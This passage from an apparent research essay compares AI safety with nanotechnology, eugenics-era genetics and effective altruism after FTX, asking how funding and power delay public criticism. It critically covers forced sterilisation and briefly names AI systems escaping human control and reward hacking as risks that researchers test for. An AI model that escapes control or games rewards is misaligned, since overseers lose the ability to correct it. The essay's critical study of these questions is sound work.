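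Jones thinks this is misleading at almost every point. He argues that Feynman's lecture was a loose set of ideas, some of which came true in computing without assemblers, and that Drexler's contribution was more original than his supporters admit, because he took much of it from cell biology, which Feynman had barely touched. Jones also estimated that only a quarter to a third of the world's nanotechnology research took place in the United States, and scientists in China, Korea and Japan were not diverting money that Drexler had raised in Washington.

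Jones has the better evidence on where the research came from. The scanning tunnelling microscope dates from 1981 and fullerenes from 1985, both before Drexler's book. Drexler has a stronger claim to have influenced the funding. Smalley, the programme's leading scientific advocate, credited Drexler's book with getting him started. Some politicians also had Drexler's ideas in mind. During the House debate in 2003, Representative Michael Burgess looked forward to "an age of self-replication". Even so, the lobbyist's account of medical research budgets suggests that physical scientists would have looked for a common label even if Drexler had written nothing.

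Granqvist and Laurila found that popular stories influenced the field mainly by making officials and the public receptive, and less through direct contact between futurists and scientists. During the 1990s, scientists adopted the word "nanotechnology" and much of the utopian language to win support, and one pioneering physicist said that some colleagues had hyped the field "way beyond Drexler". After 2000, they tried to get rid of the frightening part of that vision, with limited success. They kept promising to transform the world and talking about self-replication in a chemical sense, which most people couldn't distinguish from Drexler's.

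The word also attracted people who had no interest in the original dispute. *Field Expansion and Contraction* (Grodal, 2018) covers five communities from the early 1980s to 2005. Futurists and government officials at first welcomed a wide definition of nanotechnology because it brought in money and attention. The money then drew entrepreneurs, service providers and scientists, some of whom stretched the definition further. Once many newcomers were competing for the same resources, the futurists and officials tried to narrow the field again.

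Grodal places the futurists at the core and the scientists at the edge, while Granqvist and Laurila do the reverse, because the two papers judge position by different things. The futurists identified with nanotechnology most strongly, and most scientists in the early 2000s still called themselves chemists or physicists, but the scientists had far more prestige. The futurists could therefore lose control of nanotechnology to people for whom it was a convenient label. *How Does a Grand Challenge Become Displaced?*, which covers the same five communities, finds that the methods that won broad support for molecular manufacturing also helped to replace it with less ambitious goals.

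### What the money changed

The clearest change was in how scientists treated a radical claim they could not test. In the mid-1990s eminent chemists spoke at Foresight's conferences. By 2001 they were publicly calling Foresight's central idea a fantasy, although no experiment had refuted it. Foresight also adjusted, and in January 2004 Peterson told members to expect more emphasis on benefits. She and Drexler both wanted to say less about self-replication so that people would take them seriously, not because they had concluded that the danger was smaller.

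Several groups enforced this, rather than a single authority. Federal agencies gave Foresight's members no grants, and the members recognised that this hurt their standing. The industry group went to Congress, and prominent scientists used ridicule, a case of what Gieryn calls excluding rivals. In April 2003 Peterson and the futurist Ray Kurzweil testified to Congress about the social effects of nanotechnology, and long-term risks dominated the hearing. In December the programme held a major workshop on the same subject but invited no futurists.

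Advocates had to promise benefits large enough to justify billions of dollars, while leaving out any dangers that would make voters nervous. They also had to appear united. Many scientists thought the definition of nanotechnology was too broad to be useful, but they presented it fairly consistently to outsiders.

The timing suggests that both rewards and opposition influenced what scientists said. Smalley dismissed self-replicating machines in written evidence to Congress in June 1999, while scientists were seeking the money and ten months before Joy's essay. Attacks on Drexler became much more common after the essay. None of these studies compares scientists who depended on the programme with similar ones who didn't, which would be a better test.

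Forecasts with dates can be used to check both sides. Creative Loafing, an American weekly, reported in 2002 that Drexler had predicted large-scale applications by 2007. Elon University has preserved a forecast he gave *Wired* in 1993.

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Drexler, 1992: large-scale applications of nanotechnology by 2007 | No molecular manufacturing by 2007 |
| Drexler, 1993: around 2015, devices of molecular size could let a million of that era's supercomputers fit in a pocket | Nothing close by 2015 |
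| Smalley, 1999: nanotechnology will revolutionise industry and people's lives | No date or measure, so impossible to score |
| Smalley, 2003: there will be no self-replicating mechanical nanobot | None so far |

Drexler was far too optimistic about dates. A forecast of when something will exist has to allow for whether anyone will pay for it, so his supporters can't excuse the error by saying that the government never paid for the research. Smalley's prediction has held for 23 years, but this is only modest evidence that he was right, because so few people have tried to prove him wrong.

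Drexler made both of his failed forecasts years before the National Nanotechnology Initiative existed, so its money can't have caused them. A different weakness came with the programme. Its advocates compared nanotechnology to the steam engine and electric light, but defined it so broadly that one physicist told Granqvist and Laurila "failure is not an option". By early 2004, shops were selling stain-resistant trousers and sunscreens made with simple nanotechnology. Under the broad definition, anyone who counts those products as large-scale applications can say that even Drexler's forecast for 2007 was right.

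### How far AI safety resembles it

The AI safety community's largest funder, now called Coefficient Giving, has already looked to nanotechnology for lessons. In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, a report for that funder, Muehlhauser (2017) chose cases partly because they resembled the young field of AI risk. He thought hostility between chemists and Drexler's supporters had plausibly stunted molecular nanotechnology. He partly blamed the supporters, for courting the public before they had done much technical work and for disparaging scientists in neighboring fields. He described most of his case studies as quick and impressionistic, but the order of Drexler's books fits his account, since the popular *Engines of Creation* came out six years before the technical *Nanosystems*.

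AI safety also began with writers who promised or feared a transformed world, and few specialists took them seriously at the time. Now that funders offer large sums for "AI safety", researchers have a reason to use the label for work they would have done anyway, as physicists and chemists did with "nanotechnology". The nanotechnology case suggests checking what share of the money goes to the problems that the early members raised, such as AI systems escaping human control, and whether that share falls as the total grows.

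The comparison is weaker when it comes to power. Drexler's supporters had a newsletter, a conference and some prizes, and they depended on the goodwill of people who controlled far more resources. The early advocates of AI safety have their own wealthy donors, and some of their allies work inside frontier labs. Like Foresight's members, they can lose grants and invitations, but they can also withhold them from others.

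Evidence is also much easier to get in AI safety than it was in the nanotechnology debate. Drexler and Smalley were arguing about a machine that did not exist, so each could dismiss the other's theory without an experiment to prove him wrong. AI safety researchers can test present-day models for reward hacking or attempts to escape. Their claims about much more capable future models are harder to test, and on those claims they are closer to Drexler's position in 2003.

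## Why were early geneticists slow to correct eugenics?

Early geneticists could test many of their ideas by breeding plants and animals, and within a few years some had found serious mistakes in eugenics. Few said so in public before 1925. By then Congress had passed an immigration law that eugenicists had campaigned for, and American states were sterilising people officials considered unfit to have children.

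Eugenics, which the English scientist Francis Galton named in 1883, was an attempt to improve a population's heredity by influencing who had children. Its supporters encouraged people they thought gifted to have larger families, and tried to stop others from having children by confining or sterilising them. Forced sterilisation would have been wrong even if the science behind it had been perfect. Why scientists took so long to correct errors they knew about is a separate question, and the only one relevant to AI safety, whose aims are nothing like those of eugenics.

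### The quarrel over Mendel

In 1900 several botanists drew attention to pea experiments that the monk Gregor Mendel had published in the 1860s. On the usual reading of his results, a pea plant inherits two factors for each trait, one from each parent. Peas are green only if both factors are for green, so biologists call green a "recessive" trait. The Cambridge zoologist William Bateson, who had been crossing plants for years, became Mendel's leading advocate and later coined the word "genetics". He believed that important traits came in distinct types and that evolution could move in jumps.

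The zoologist W. F. R. Weldon and the mathematician Karl Pearson led a rival school, the biometricians, who studied heredity by measuring large numbers of animals. Weldon found that his crabs differed by small degrees and concluded that evolution was gradual. He also pointed out that peas other than Mendel's often ranged continuously from yellow to green, and he suspected that Mendel's tidy ratios came from heavy inbreeding.

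Bateson and Weldon had been friends since their student days. *Weldon, Bateson, and the origins of genetics* (Davis, 2022) traces how they fell out after Weldon criticised Bateson's 1894 book in *Nature*. Weldon and Pearson founded their own journal, *Biometrika*, in 1901. By 1904 the editor of *Nature* was refusing to print any more letters from Bateson and Weldon about their dispute. That year Bateson attacked gradual selection in his presidential address to the zoologists at a large scientific meeting in Cambridge. Weldon argued back on the spot, and the chair gave up on restoring order. Two years later Weldon died of pneumonia at 46, leaving an unfinished book that tried to combine Mendel's factors with statistics.

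Bateson had little power at first, and Cambridge passed him over for promotion for more than a decade. By 1912, though, his ally Reginald Punnett held a new chair of genetics there, while Pearson had a laboratory and a journal in London. Each school could go on training students without persuading the other. According to Paul (2001), in *A Statistical Viewpoint on the Testing of Historical Hypotheses*, Pearson had suggested in 1904 that many factors acting together might produce smooth variation. But Ronald Fisher, a young statistician, did not show in detail until 1918 that Mendel's factors could account for the biometricians' measurements. Davis thinks the feud may have delayed that progress.

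The Mendelians were right that heredity works through separate factors, regardless of who held academic posts. Those posts had more influence on what students learned about people. *Eugenics and the Genetics Society* (Aylward, Fairbanks and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cambridge students learned to see heredity as fixing a person's traits, while Weldon's followers at Oxford taught that every trait depends on both heredity and environment. Fisher studied at Cambridge and supported eugenics all his life. J. B. S. Haldane and Julian Huxley studied at Oxford and later attacked cruder forms of eugenics. Three careers are a small sample, but they fit the historian Gregory Radick's view, summarised in *'Almost nothing is firmly established'*, that Weldon's early death let Bateson's more fatalistic genetics prevail.

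### From family charts to federal law

In the United States, eugenics brought geneticists money and attention from politicians, few of whom cared about basic research such as how maize inherits its colour. The biologist Charles Davenport already ran a research station at Cold Spring Harbor, New York, for the Carnegie Institution of Washington, a wealthy scientific foundation. In 1910 the Harriman family paid to set up the Eugenics Record Office there, which the Carnegie Institution later took over. Davenport was its director and Harry Laughlin its superintendent.

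The office sent fieldworkers to collect family histories, which its researchers turned into charts of inheritance. Allen (2011), in *Eugenics and Modern Biology*, gives the example of William Dack of Pennsylvania, who had been dead for almost fifty years when a fieldworker described him as "a peculiar, silly old fellow" based on his neighbours' memories. Davenport thought that a single recessive factor caused "feeblemindedness", a vague label for people whom doctors or officials judged to have low intelligence. If two apparently normal parents had a feebleminded child, researchers assumed that both parents carried the factor and searched for ancestors who might have been feebleminded. In 1919 Davenport even published a claim that love of the sea was a Mendelian trait in naval families.

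David Heron, who worked in Pearson's laboratory, attacked the American research in 1913. He found descriptions that didn't match the tables, ratios that didn't fit Mendel's, and inconsistent classifications of people. He also thought their advice was dangerous. According to Prof Joe Cain's *Heron (1913) Mendelism and the Problem of Mental Defect*, he objected to the rule that "weakness should marry strength" because, under the Americans' own theory, the children would look normal and pass the defect on unseen.

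Davenport (1913) answered Heron within months in *Science*, with *A reply to Dr. Heron's strictures*, and American research went on much as before. The historians Hamish Spencer and Diane Paul called their article on the episode *The failure of a scientific critique* (1998). Heron was a keen eugenicist who wanted to protect the cause from bad research, so he gave nobody a reason to abandon eugenics. American Mendelians could also dismiss him as a member of the rival school.

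Laughlin took the office's ideas to Congress. In 1921 he asked prisons across the country for the nationalities of their inmates, then divided each group's share of prisoners by its share of the population. A score of 1 meant the two shares were equal. Northern Europeans scored 1 or less, and southern and eastern Europeans scored well above 1. Laughlin presented this to a House committee as evidence that some nationalities inherited a tendency to crime.

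Joseph Gilman, who taught at the University of Pittsburgh's business school, published a critique in 1924. Most prisoners were young men, and so were many immigrants, but Laughlin had not corrected for age or sex. If only men went to prison, all men were equally likely to go, and men made up 50% of the population but 65% of an immigrant group, that group would score 1.3 even though its men were no more criminal than other men. Laughlin had also compared prisoners from 1921 with the census of 1910, which missed everyone who had arrived since. He defended this by saying that immigrants took time to end up in prison. Finally, prisons in the north-east, where most immigrants lived, had been the most likely to reply.

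Congress passed a strict immigration law the same year, with low quotas for southern and eastern Europe. Laughlin's figures may not have made much difference, since Congress had already set temporary quotas in 1921. Virginia also passed a law in 1924 that allowed the forcible sterilisation of people in institutions. The Supreme Court upheld it in *Buck v. Bell* in 1927, with the help of testimony from geneticists.

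### How much could sterilisation achieve?

In 1912 Davenport predicted that if the country kept "defectives" from having children for one generation, their number would "be reduced to practically nothing". Anyone who accepted his theory of a single recessive factor could check this with some algebra.

Everyone has two copies of the gene. Let *q* be the proportion of all copies in the population that are the recessive version. If people choose partners at random, a child has a *q*² chance of getting two recessive copies and so showing the trait. For a trait that affects 1 person in 100, *q* is 0.1. Carriers, who have one recessive copy and look normal, make up 2*q*(1 − *q*) of the population, or 18% in this example. They have 90% of the recessive copies, and people who show the trait have the other 10%.

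Now suppose that no affected person has children. Only carriers and people without the recessive gene become parents, and half of the carriers' copies are recessive. In the next generation the proportion of recessive copies is therefore:

q₁ = q₀(1 − q₀) / [(1 − q₀)² + 2q₀(1 − q₀)] = q₀ / (1 + q₀)

Repeating the step for *n* generations gives:

qₙ = q₀ / (1 + n·q₀), so n = 1/qₙ − 1/q₀

If the trait starts at 1 in 100, 1/q₀ is 10. Reducing it to 1 in 1,000, where 1/q is about 31.6, takes about 22 generations. Reducing it to 1 in 10,000, where 1/q is 100, takes 90 generations from the start.

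| Generations without affected parents | People affected per 10,000 | Total fall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | none |
| 1 | 83 | 17.4% |
| 3 | 59 | 41% |
| 22 | 10 | 90% |
| 90 | 1 | 99% |

The number of affected people falls quickly at first, then very slowly, because a growing share of the remaining genes is in carriers. After one generation, more than four-fifths of the cases would remain, far short of what Davenport had promised.

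In 1917 the Harvard geneticist Edward East pointed out how much feeblemindedness might be hidden in carriers, and estimated that 3 people in 1,000 showed it. With help from the mathematician G. H. Hardy, Punnett calculated that cutting the rate from 3 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 would take more than 250 generations, or about 8,000 years. The formula above gives nearly 300 generations.

Punnett and East both supported eugenics, and wanted to identify carriers and restrict their reproduction too, which at East's rate would have affected about one person in ten. But critics, including some at a British Medical Association debate in 1923, quoted Punnett's figure of 8,000 years as proof that sterilisation was pointless.

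Fisher replied in 1924, using Punnett's own assumptions. He started at 1 case in 100 and reported the fall in frequency after each generation, which was 17.4% after one and more than 40% after three. He and Punnett did not disagree about the algebra; they were describing different parts of the same curve. But Fisher's starting point helped his argument, because at East's 3 in 1,000 the first generation brings a fall of only about 10%.

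Fisher also argued that feebleminded people tended to marry each other, which would make sterilisation work faster. When Hardy (1908) first set out the principle behind these calculations, he warned that the results would differ if people did not choose partners at random. But Fisher relied on family data from the psychologist Henry Goddard, and later researchers found that parts of it were embellished and fabricated.

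The British Eugenics Society, which was campaigning for voluntary sterilisation, distributed thousands of copies of Fisher's article. Aylward and McGuire (2025) found in *Defective data* that the society's president asked Fisher for another paper, "something technical and rather difficult to understand", to show doctors that genetics was more complicated than they assumed.

The doctors were unimpressed. The psychiatrist Alfred Tredgold had found that only about 5% of certified "defectives" had parents who were also certified. On Punnett's assumptions, about 19% should have had at least one affected parent. People in institutions had few chances to have children, which might explain part of the gap, but the theory still fit Tredgold's data on real families poorly. By the end of 1930 the society had removed the 17% figure from its pamphlet. It kept campaigning, and after Parliament rejected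 its bill in 1931 by 167 votes to 89, it argued instead that poor people deserved the same access to sterilisation as the rich.

### Why the mathematics changed few minds

Under the assumptions of the time, sterilisation could have appreciably reduced the share of "mental defectives". Eugenicists did not think the trait was rare, and a fall of 17% in a generation would have been appreciable. Eugenics Archive's *Criticism of Eugenics* wrongly says that the work of Hardy and the German physician Wilhelm Weinberg showed sterilisation would never have such an effect. Many people still believe that genetics defeated eugenics.

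Paul, who had studied the question with Spencer, doubts that the mathematics ended support for eugenics. Hardy and Weinberg published in 1908, and by the early 1920s geneticists understood what their result implied for sterilisation. Yet Germany, Japan and all the Scandinavian countries adopted compulsory sterilisation laws between 1933 and 1940. East and Punnett, who had worked out the difficulty, remained eugenicists. Paul found nobody committed to eugenics who gave it up because of the calculation.

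Early geneticists had no logical need to correct eugenics, because someone who thinks it good to prevent any case of an inherited defect can accept slow progress. Herbert Jennings, a zoologist at Johns Hopkins University who explained the calculation to the public, also wrote that "every case saved is a gain". Because of the calculation, eugenicists stopped promising to eliminate feeblemindedness in a generation or two, but they did not change their policy.

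The historian Nils Roll-Hansen gives science more credit, arguing that new findings can take a long time to affect practice. Paul admits that her evidence can't rule this out. She studied a small number of famous scientists, who may not have been typical. Sterilisation laws are also an imperfect measure of belief in genetics, because many people supported them because they thought mentally disabled people made bad parents or cost too much to keep in institutions. The Depression made the cost argument more attractive.

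Even so, Roll-Hansen's delay would have to be very long. Paul attributes the collapse of eugenics mainly to revulsion at Nazi crimes and, from the 1960s, to movements for civil rights, women's rights and patients' rights. By the 1970s people were citing the same calculation as obvious proof that eugenics was futile. The calculation had not changed since 1917, but fewer people thought the state should decide who had children.

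### Private doubts and public criticism

Some geneticists had technical doubts early. *A Warning to Eugenists* (1915) reported that G. N. Collins, a plant scientist at the US Department of Agriculture, thought human traits could not yet be completely analyzed. The *Journal of Heredity* printed his article. In *Feeble-mindedness* (1915), a review of Goddard's research, the journal's editor accepted that visible traits were complex but called this a question of "secondary importance" beside the threat to "the whole race".

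Thomas Hunt Morgan, a leading American geneticist, resigned from a committee of the American Breeders' Association in 1915 because he thought it was claiming more than it could justify. He explained this in a private letter to Davenport. Allen found that other geneticists also expressed their doubts only in letters, so the public had good reason to think that the whole field approved of eugenics. The anthropologist Franz Boas, who was outside the field, complained publicly in a magazine in 1916 that eugenicists assumed traits were hereditary without first finding out whether they were.

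The Carnegie Institution learned that the eugenics research it funded was poor long before the public did. In 1923 its president asked Morgan, Raymond Pearl and other geneticists about the research at Cold Spring Harbor, and they told him that most of it was second- or third-rate. A visiting committee criticised the Eugenics Record Office in 1930, and another report later in the decade called its system for indexing records futile. Carnegie stopped funding the office only at the end of 1939, after Davenport had retired and while Laughlin was in poor health.

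Open criticism became more common in the mid-1920s. Jennings gave Congress written evidence against Laughlin's claim that southern and eastern Europeans were genetically inferior, and published an article based on it in 1924. Gilman dealt with the statistics, and Jennings attacked the conclusion that Laughlin drew from them. He argued that the same genes can produce very different people in different conditions, so Laughlin could not infer a nationality's heredity from its prison record. In a 1925 book, Morgan wrote that families share poverty and bad company as well as genes, and that social reform might work faster than selection. In 1927 Pearl, who had once supported eugenics, attacked it in the *American Mercury*, a magazine for general readers.

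Allen suggests that the immigration debate and *Buck v. Bell* prompted much of this correction, because geneticists could now see politicians acting on bad science. If so, the correction came too late to prevent the policies that provoked it.

There is little sign that critics lost their jobs. Oscar Riddle, a physiologist at Davenport's own research station, told a eugenics conference in 1928 that environment mattered as much as genes, and stayed at the station until 1945. Lionel Penrose, a doctor who spent much of his career attacking eugenics, became Galton Professor of Eugenics in London despite Fisher's disapproval. But both were established scientists, and historians are much less likely to have heard of junior researchers who kept quiet to protect their careers.

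Scientific societies also had reasons for silence. Bateson sympathised with eugenics but wanted to keep genetics apart from it, as a pure science free to choose its own problems. Gieryn calls this kind of effort to protect a field's autonomy boundary-work. The separation also gave geneticists an excuse to ignore what others did with their findings. In 1934 a member of Britain's Genetical Society, disturbed by Nazi claims about "Jewish blood", proposed that its committee be free to comment in the press on scientific questions about heredity. Haldane, who was president and detested the Nazis, privately feared that "more harm would be done by splitting the society than good by protesting". The members voted the proposal down ten to five, although another scientific body had already spoken out.

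Even some of the best-known critics of eugenics wanted a different form of it. In 1939 Haldane and 22 other geneticists signed a statement, now known as the Geneticists' Manifesto, which opened by asking how best to improve the world's population genetically. They argued that this required a fairer economic system, and they thought selection could raise the average person nearly to the level of the most gifted within a fairly small number of generations. Bodmer, Bailey and colleagues (2021), in *The outstanding scientist, R.A. Fisher*, point out that this went far beyond what Fisher had proposed. Bodmer was Fisher's student, and critics read the article as a defence of Fisher, but the manifesto's wording supports the point.

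### Why the correction took so long

Bateson and Weldon argued in print for years about flowers and peas, yet Morgan put his doubts about eugenics, a far more consequential subject, in a letter. Geneticists seem to have applied the standard Merton called organised scepticism more openly to rivals than to allies. These two examples don't show that the standard declined over time, because they involve different people in different countries. Separate evidence is needed to show whether people in AI safety are similarly reluctant to criticise allies.

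Shared beliefs probably explain more of the delay than money does. During the First World War, Britain's Eugenics Education Society paid Fisher £100 a year for a quarter of his time, and he wrote some of his important early papers in its offices. But he was already promoting eugenics as an undergraduate in 1911. Punnett ended an early textbook on Mendel with a case for eugenics before he had a professorship to protect. Funders and societies mostly rewarded people who already agreed with them, but they could still prolong mistakes. Carnegie kept the Eugenics Record Office open for sixteen years after its own advisers had condemned most of the work at Cold Spring Harbor.

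Campaigners needed simple causes, precise numbers and the approval of experts. Davenport attributed feeblemindedness to a single factor, and Fisher gave them a precise figure, 17.4%. In 1927, after Bateson's death, the Eugenics Society asked members of the Genetical Society to join, because politicians and doctors would not take heredity seriously without biologists' support. Careful geneticists had little to offer such a campaign. Morgan, for example, thought nobody could yet say where feeblemindedness began or what caused it.

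Early geneticists' predictions went wrong mostly because of untested assumptions. Geneticists had disproved Davenport's forecast on paper by 1917, but they argued for years afterwards about how fast selection would remove a single factor whose existence they had not established. In 1938 Penrose published a survey of patients at an institution in Colchester, which showed that mental disability had many causes, both genetic and environmental. Fisher also expected civilisation to decline because abler people had fewer children. According to Bodmer and colleagues, later data did not support the simple link he had assumed between intelligence and family size.

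Letters and funders' files revealed a ten-year delay between Morgan's private resignation and his published criticism. The same comparison would be a useful test for the AI safety community, if researchers can find out when members first raised a mistake in private and when somebody corrected it in public.

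## What did sudden money do to effective altruism?

Effective altruism (EA) supplied AI safety with many of its early staff and donors, and EA's funding grew very quickly. EA members discussed the effects at length on public forums, so we know a lot about what they feared the money was doing to them, but it is harder to establish whether they were right.

### Slow growth by choice

Effective altruism began with small groups of people comparing charities. GiveWell, which two former hedge fund analysts founded in 2007, published detailed estimates of how much good a donation could do. In 2009 the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill started Giving What We Can in Oxford, and its members pledged to give away at least a tenth of their income. Within a few years Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna were working with GiveWell, and that partnership grew into Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient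 Giving.

Effective altruists admired self-criticism. Bostrom had suggested that people try to write the strongest case against their own deepest beliefs. In *A critique of effective altruism*, Kuhn (2013) set out to do this for the movement, but settled on more moderate criticisms that he found more plausible. Another early post, *The outside critics of effective altruism*, urged members to ask people how the movement had failed them, because it was growing fast and its culture was becoming fixed.

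The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs the movement's main conferences and forum, worried that publicity would distort its ideas. In *The fidelity model of spreading ideas*, Vaughan (2017) compared the problem to the game of telephone, in which a whispered message changes as it passes from person to person. Most of the detail gets through in a long conversation or at a conference, so these have high "fidelity". A political argument on Twitter has low fidelity because it leaves no room for depth or useful feedback and makes people less open to changing their views.

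Vaughan's main example was "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate. The full argument covers who would otherwise have taken the job and what else the donor could have done. Newspapers reduced it to advice to join Wall Street and save the world. Vaughan feared people who heard the crude version would dislike it and be harder to persuade later. Vaughan also thought the ideas might weaken until they differed little from what most people already believed, but was unsure how serious that risk was. CEA became sceptical of mass media as a result.

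The fidelity model is about transmitting ideas accurately, which does not help if the ideas are wrong. Recruiting through long conversations with existing members may also favour people who already think like those members.

### A donor arrives and disappears

Sam Bankman-Fried took up earning to give as a student, after meeting MacAskill, and became a billionaire through FTX, his cryptocurrency exchange. In February 2022 his foundation launched the FTX Future Fund, which planned to give away at least $100 million that year, and perhaps $1 billion, to improve humanity's long-term prospects. AI safety was among its priorities. A handful of staff ran the fund and gave dozens of other people budgets to distribute. Rowe (2022), in *Critiques of EA that I want to read*, welcomed this but thought it only slightly increased the number of people who decided what got funded.

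Effective altruists had also become less wary of publicity. In August 2022 MacAskill, who had a new book out, was on the cover of *Time*.

That November, FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their money, but about $8 billion was missing and the company could not pay them. The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Many grantees never received what the fund had promised them. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

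### Fear of offending funders

Complaints about donors' influence started before the Future Fund existed. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) argued that existing methods of studying existential risk were unfit for purpose and might even increase the danger. It focused on the "techno-utopian approach", which considers a catastrophe so bad partly because it would prevent a vast, technologically advanced future in space. People who don't share that vision might assess the same risks differently.

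In the forum post *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp described what happened when they circulated drafts of their paper. They published version 28 after more than 20 people had reviewed the paper, about half of them chosen because they were likely to disagree. Many reviewers engaged carefully with the arguments. Others accused the pair of bad intentions, and some tried to stop publication, largely for fear of offending funders. Senior scholars told them privately that people who criticised the movement's central figures could lose their funding. Cremer and Kemp said they did not know whether this fear was justified, and that they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors. Some members of the movement thanked them privately but asked not to be named.

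Several funders replied in the comments. MacAskill said he was sorry and offered to help pay for critical work. One grantmaker promised that the paper would not count against its authors or their institutions. Another commenter wrote that anyone who had predicted trouble was not speaking for Open Philanthropy. Such promises are easy to make, and they don't show how funders treat critics' applications. But Cremer and Kemp did not identify a grant that anyone had lost, though fear of losing funding can silence people even if the funder would have welcomed the criticism.

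Other readers thought the paper was simply weak. One said it covered too much, asserted more than it argued and ignored obvious replies, such as the difficulty of including future generations in democratic decisions. This reader thought funders were entitled to stop paying for consistently bad arguments, but acknowledged that it is hard for them to tell good criticism of their assumptions from bad while they still hold those assumptions.

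In January 2023 about ten anonymous members published *Doing EA Better*, a critique of more than 20,000 words, most of which they had written before FTX collapsed. They described three ways in which power affected what people said:

- **Deference.** Members trusted leaders too much and mistook seniority for expertise. They also praised each other as "value-aligned", which sounds like sharing the aim of doing good. The authors said it really meant accepting a package of beliefs that the main institutions promoted, including utilitarianism.
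- **Funding.** Applicants could see which projects won grants, and knew that grantmakers had similar backgrounds and talked to each other. People with an idea that might look disloyal had good reason to drop it, even if nobody had threatened them.
- **Reputation.** Critics learned to watch their tone, add reassurances and disguise objections as naive questions, so that nobody would call them emotional or overconfident.

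The authors thought members welcomed "shallow" critiques, such as arguing that a charity should be rated 12% higher, but resisted "deep" ones that questioned basic assumptions or powerful people. Much of their evidence was personal experience, which outsiders can't check.

Similar complaints came up on LessWrong. One participant in a discussion thought that members had once argued as if in a philosophy club, where people had to put up with unwelcome truths, but now treated the same remarks as attacks. Another replied that the old habits could not work with billions of dollars at stake, and that critics needed to take more care when their claims might cost an organisation millions. The first participant drew the opposite conclusion, that the more money depends on a claim, the more important it is to find out in public whether it is true.

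*EA is very open to some kinds of critique* reposted the section on criticism from *Doing EA Better*. One reader asked for an example of a good deep critique that the movement had ignored. Another pointed out that no movement would enthusiastically fund people who called it morally corrupt, as the philosopher Alice Crary had. A reader with experience of charities and universities said people there took offence much faster. Several suspected that the aim was to make the movement more left-wing, since the post showed little interest in critics from the right.

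The authors answered elsewhere that there were few examples because fear stops people from publishing. That may be true, but it makes their claim very hard to test with published work. Better evidence would come from abandoned drafts, rejected applications and private messages, like the letters in which Morgan recorded his doubts about eugenics.

### Paying for criticism

Some members had been trying to get more criticism. In 2022, Lizka, Joshua and Fin argued in *Pre-announcing a contest for critiques and red teaming* that good criticism was undersupplied and would matter more as the movement grew. The contest drew 341 entries, and the judges gave a total of $120,000 to 31 of them.

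Few movements pay people to criticize them, and these judges rewarded more than harmless corrections. The largest prizes went to a review of GiveWell's cost-effectiveness models, a critique of an influential forecast of AI timelines and a new approach to population ethics. Runners-up included criticisms of CEA's own record and of $200 million of Open Philanthropy's grants. Michael Nielsen won $5,000 for an essay on the movement as a whole, which described "EA judo". Members tell a critic that finding better ways to do good is what effective altruism is about, so the criticism seems to support the movement and nobody has to change anything.

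Two bloggers whom many members read disagreed about the contest. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest*, praised the decision to pay for public criticism but thought the announcement encouraged entrants to soften their criticism. Scott Alexander, in *Criticism of Criticism of Criticism*, complained that effective altruists liked criticism too much. He found specific criticism more informative because he could usually predict what a sweeping attack on the movement would conclude, but could not have guessed whether a critique of one grant programme would find the programme better or worse than others.

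One entrant, who used a pseudonym for fear of harming their career, warned about conflicts of interest in taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires such as Bankman-Fried, but won nothing. *Doing EA Better* reports that readers also heavily downvoted a comment that gave reasons to be wary of him, and that the commenter eventually deleted it. FTX collapsed about ten weeks after the contest's 1 September deadline. With 341 entries, it isn't surprising that one turned out to be prescient and went unrewarded. But the judges could have recognized that the conflict of interest was serious without foreseeing a fraud.

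### What professional investors also missed

The economist Tyler Cowen observed that hardly anyone at the Future Fund had seen the existential risk to the fund itself. This made him sceptical of their ability to predict larger and more distant dangers.

Many people with more financial expertise made the same mistake. Sequoia Capital, a leading venture capital firm, wrote off more than $200 million, and Temasek, Singapore's state investment company, wrote off $275 million. These investors had a strong financial motive to examine FTX and still missed the fraud, so the movement's failure to detect it is weak evidence about its particular norms. It is also weak evidence about members' AI forecasts, since nobody was hiding AI research from them the way Bankman-Fried hid the missing money.

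Other failures did not depend on the fraud. The Future Fund relied on one man's fortune in a volatile industry, so a crash without any fraud could also have left grantees without money. Leaders held Bankman-Fried up as a model of earning to give, which risked the movement's reputation as well as its budget. Sequoia could spread its risk over many companies, but effective altruists could not spread the risk to their reputation in the same way. *Time* reported in March 2023 that people who left his trading firm in 2018 had warned several of the movement's leaders about his conduct.

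Cremer (2023), in *How effective altruists ignored risk*, partly blamed the movement's habit of bypassing institutional barriers meant to restrain favouritism and bias. She argued that this saves time but eventually reduces rigour and fairness. *Doing EA Better* argued that members trained themselves to avoid individual biases but paid too little attention to how a group distributes power. The FTX episode fits both explanations, though many institutions with ordinary checks also lost money.

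### Trust after the crash

In December 2022 the research organisation Rethink Priorities surveyed 1,312 people connected with the movement. Its *FTX Community Response Survey Results* reports that 31% had lost substantial trust in the movement's leaders or public figures. Just under half had new concerns about the heads of its main organisations, but only a quarter had new concerns about its principles. The most engaged members were more worried than others about leaders and less worried about principles.

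On average, respondents rated their satisfaction with the community about half a point lower, on a ten-point scale, than they remembered it being before the crash, but their memories may not be reliable. In *Updates on community health survey results*, Moss, Elsey and Sleegers matched some respondents to a second survey a year later. These people's average rating at the end of 2022 was 7.4, but they now remembered it as 6.9, an error about as large as the fall in the first survey. Ratings from the time are safer evidence. They averaged 7.26 in 2020, about 7.0 just after the crash and 6.77 a year later. People who had left the movement were unlikely to answer, so the true fall may have been larger.

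Lower trust can improve a group's reasoning if members had trusted their leaders too much. Moss thought that much of the community had been "extremely deferential" to its core organisations and that the crisis had made people more open to other concerns. But 31% of respondents to the second survey had stopped using the name "EA" while still promoting its ideas. They may agree with all of the movement's principles but have decided that saying so would hurt their cause.

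### Was the reasoning getting worse?

By early 2023 some longtime members were saying that the community's "epistemics", its standards of reasoning, had declined. One purchase that prompted this argument was Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford bought as a conference venue. A defender of the old standards complained that critics of the purchase talked about how it would look on Twitter without making even a rough estimate of its costs and benefits. He thought political campaigns showed what that habit leads to.

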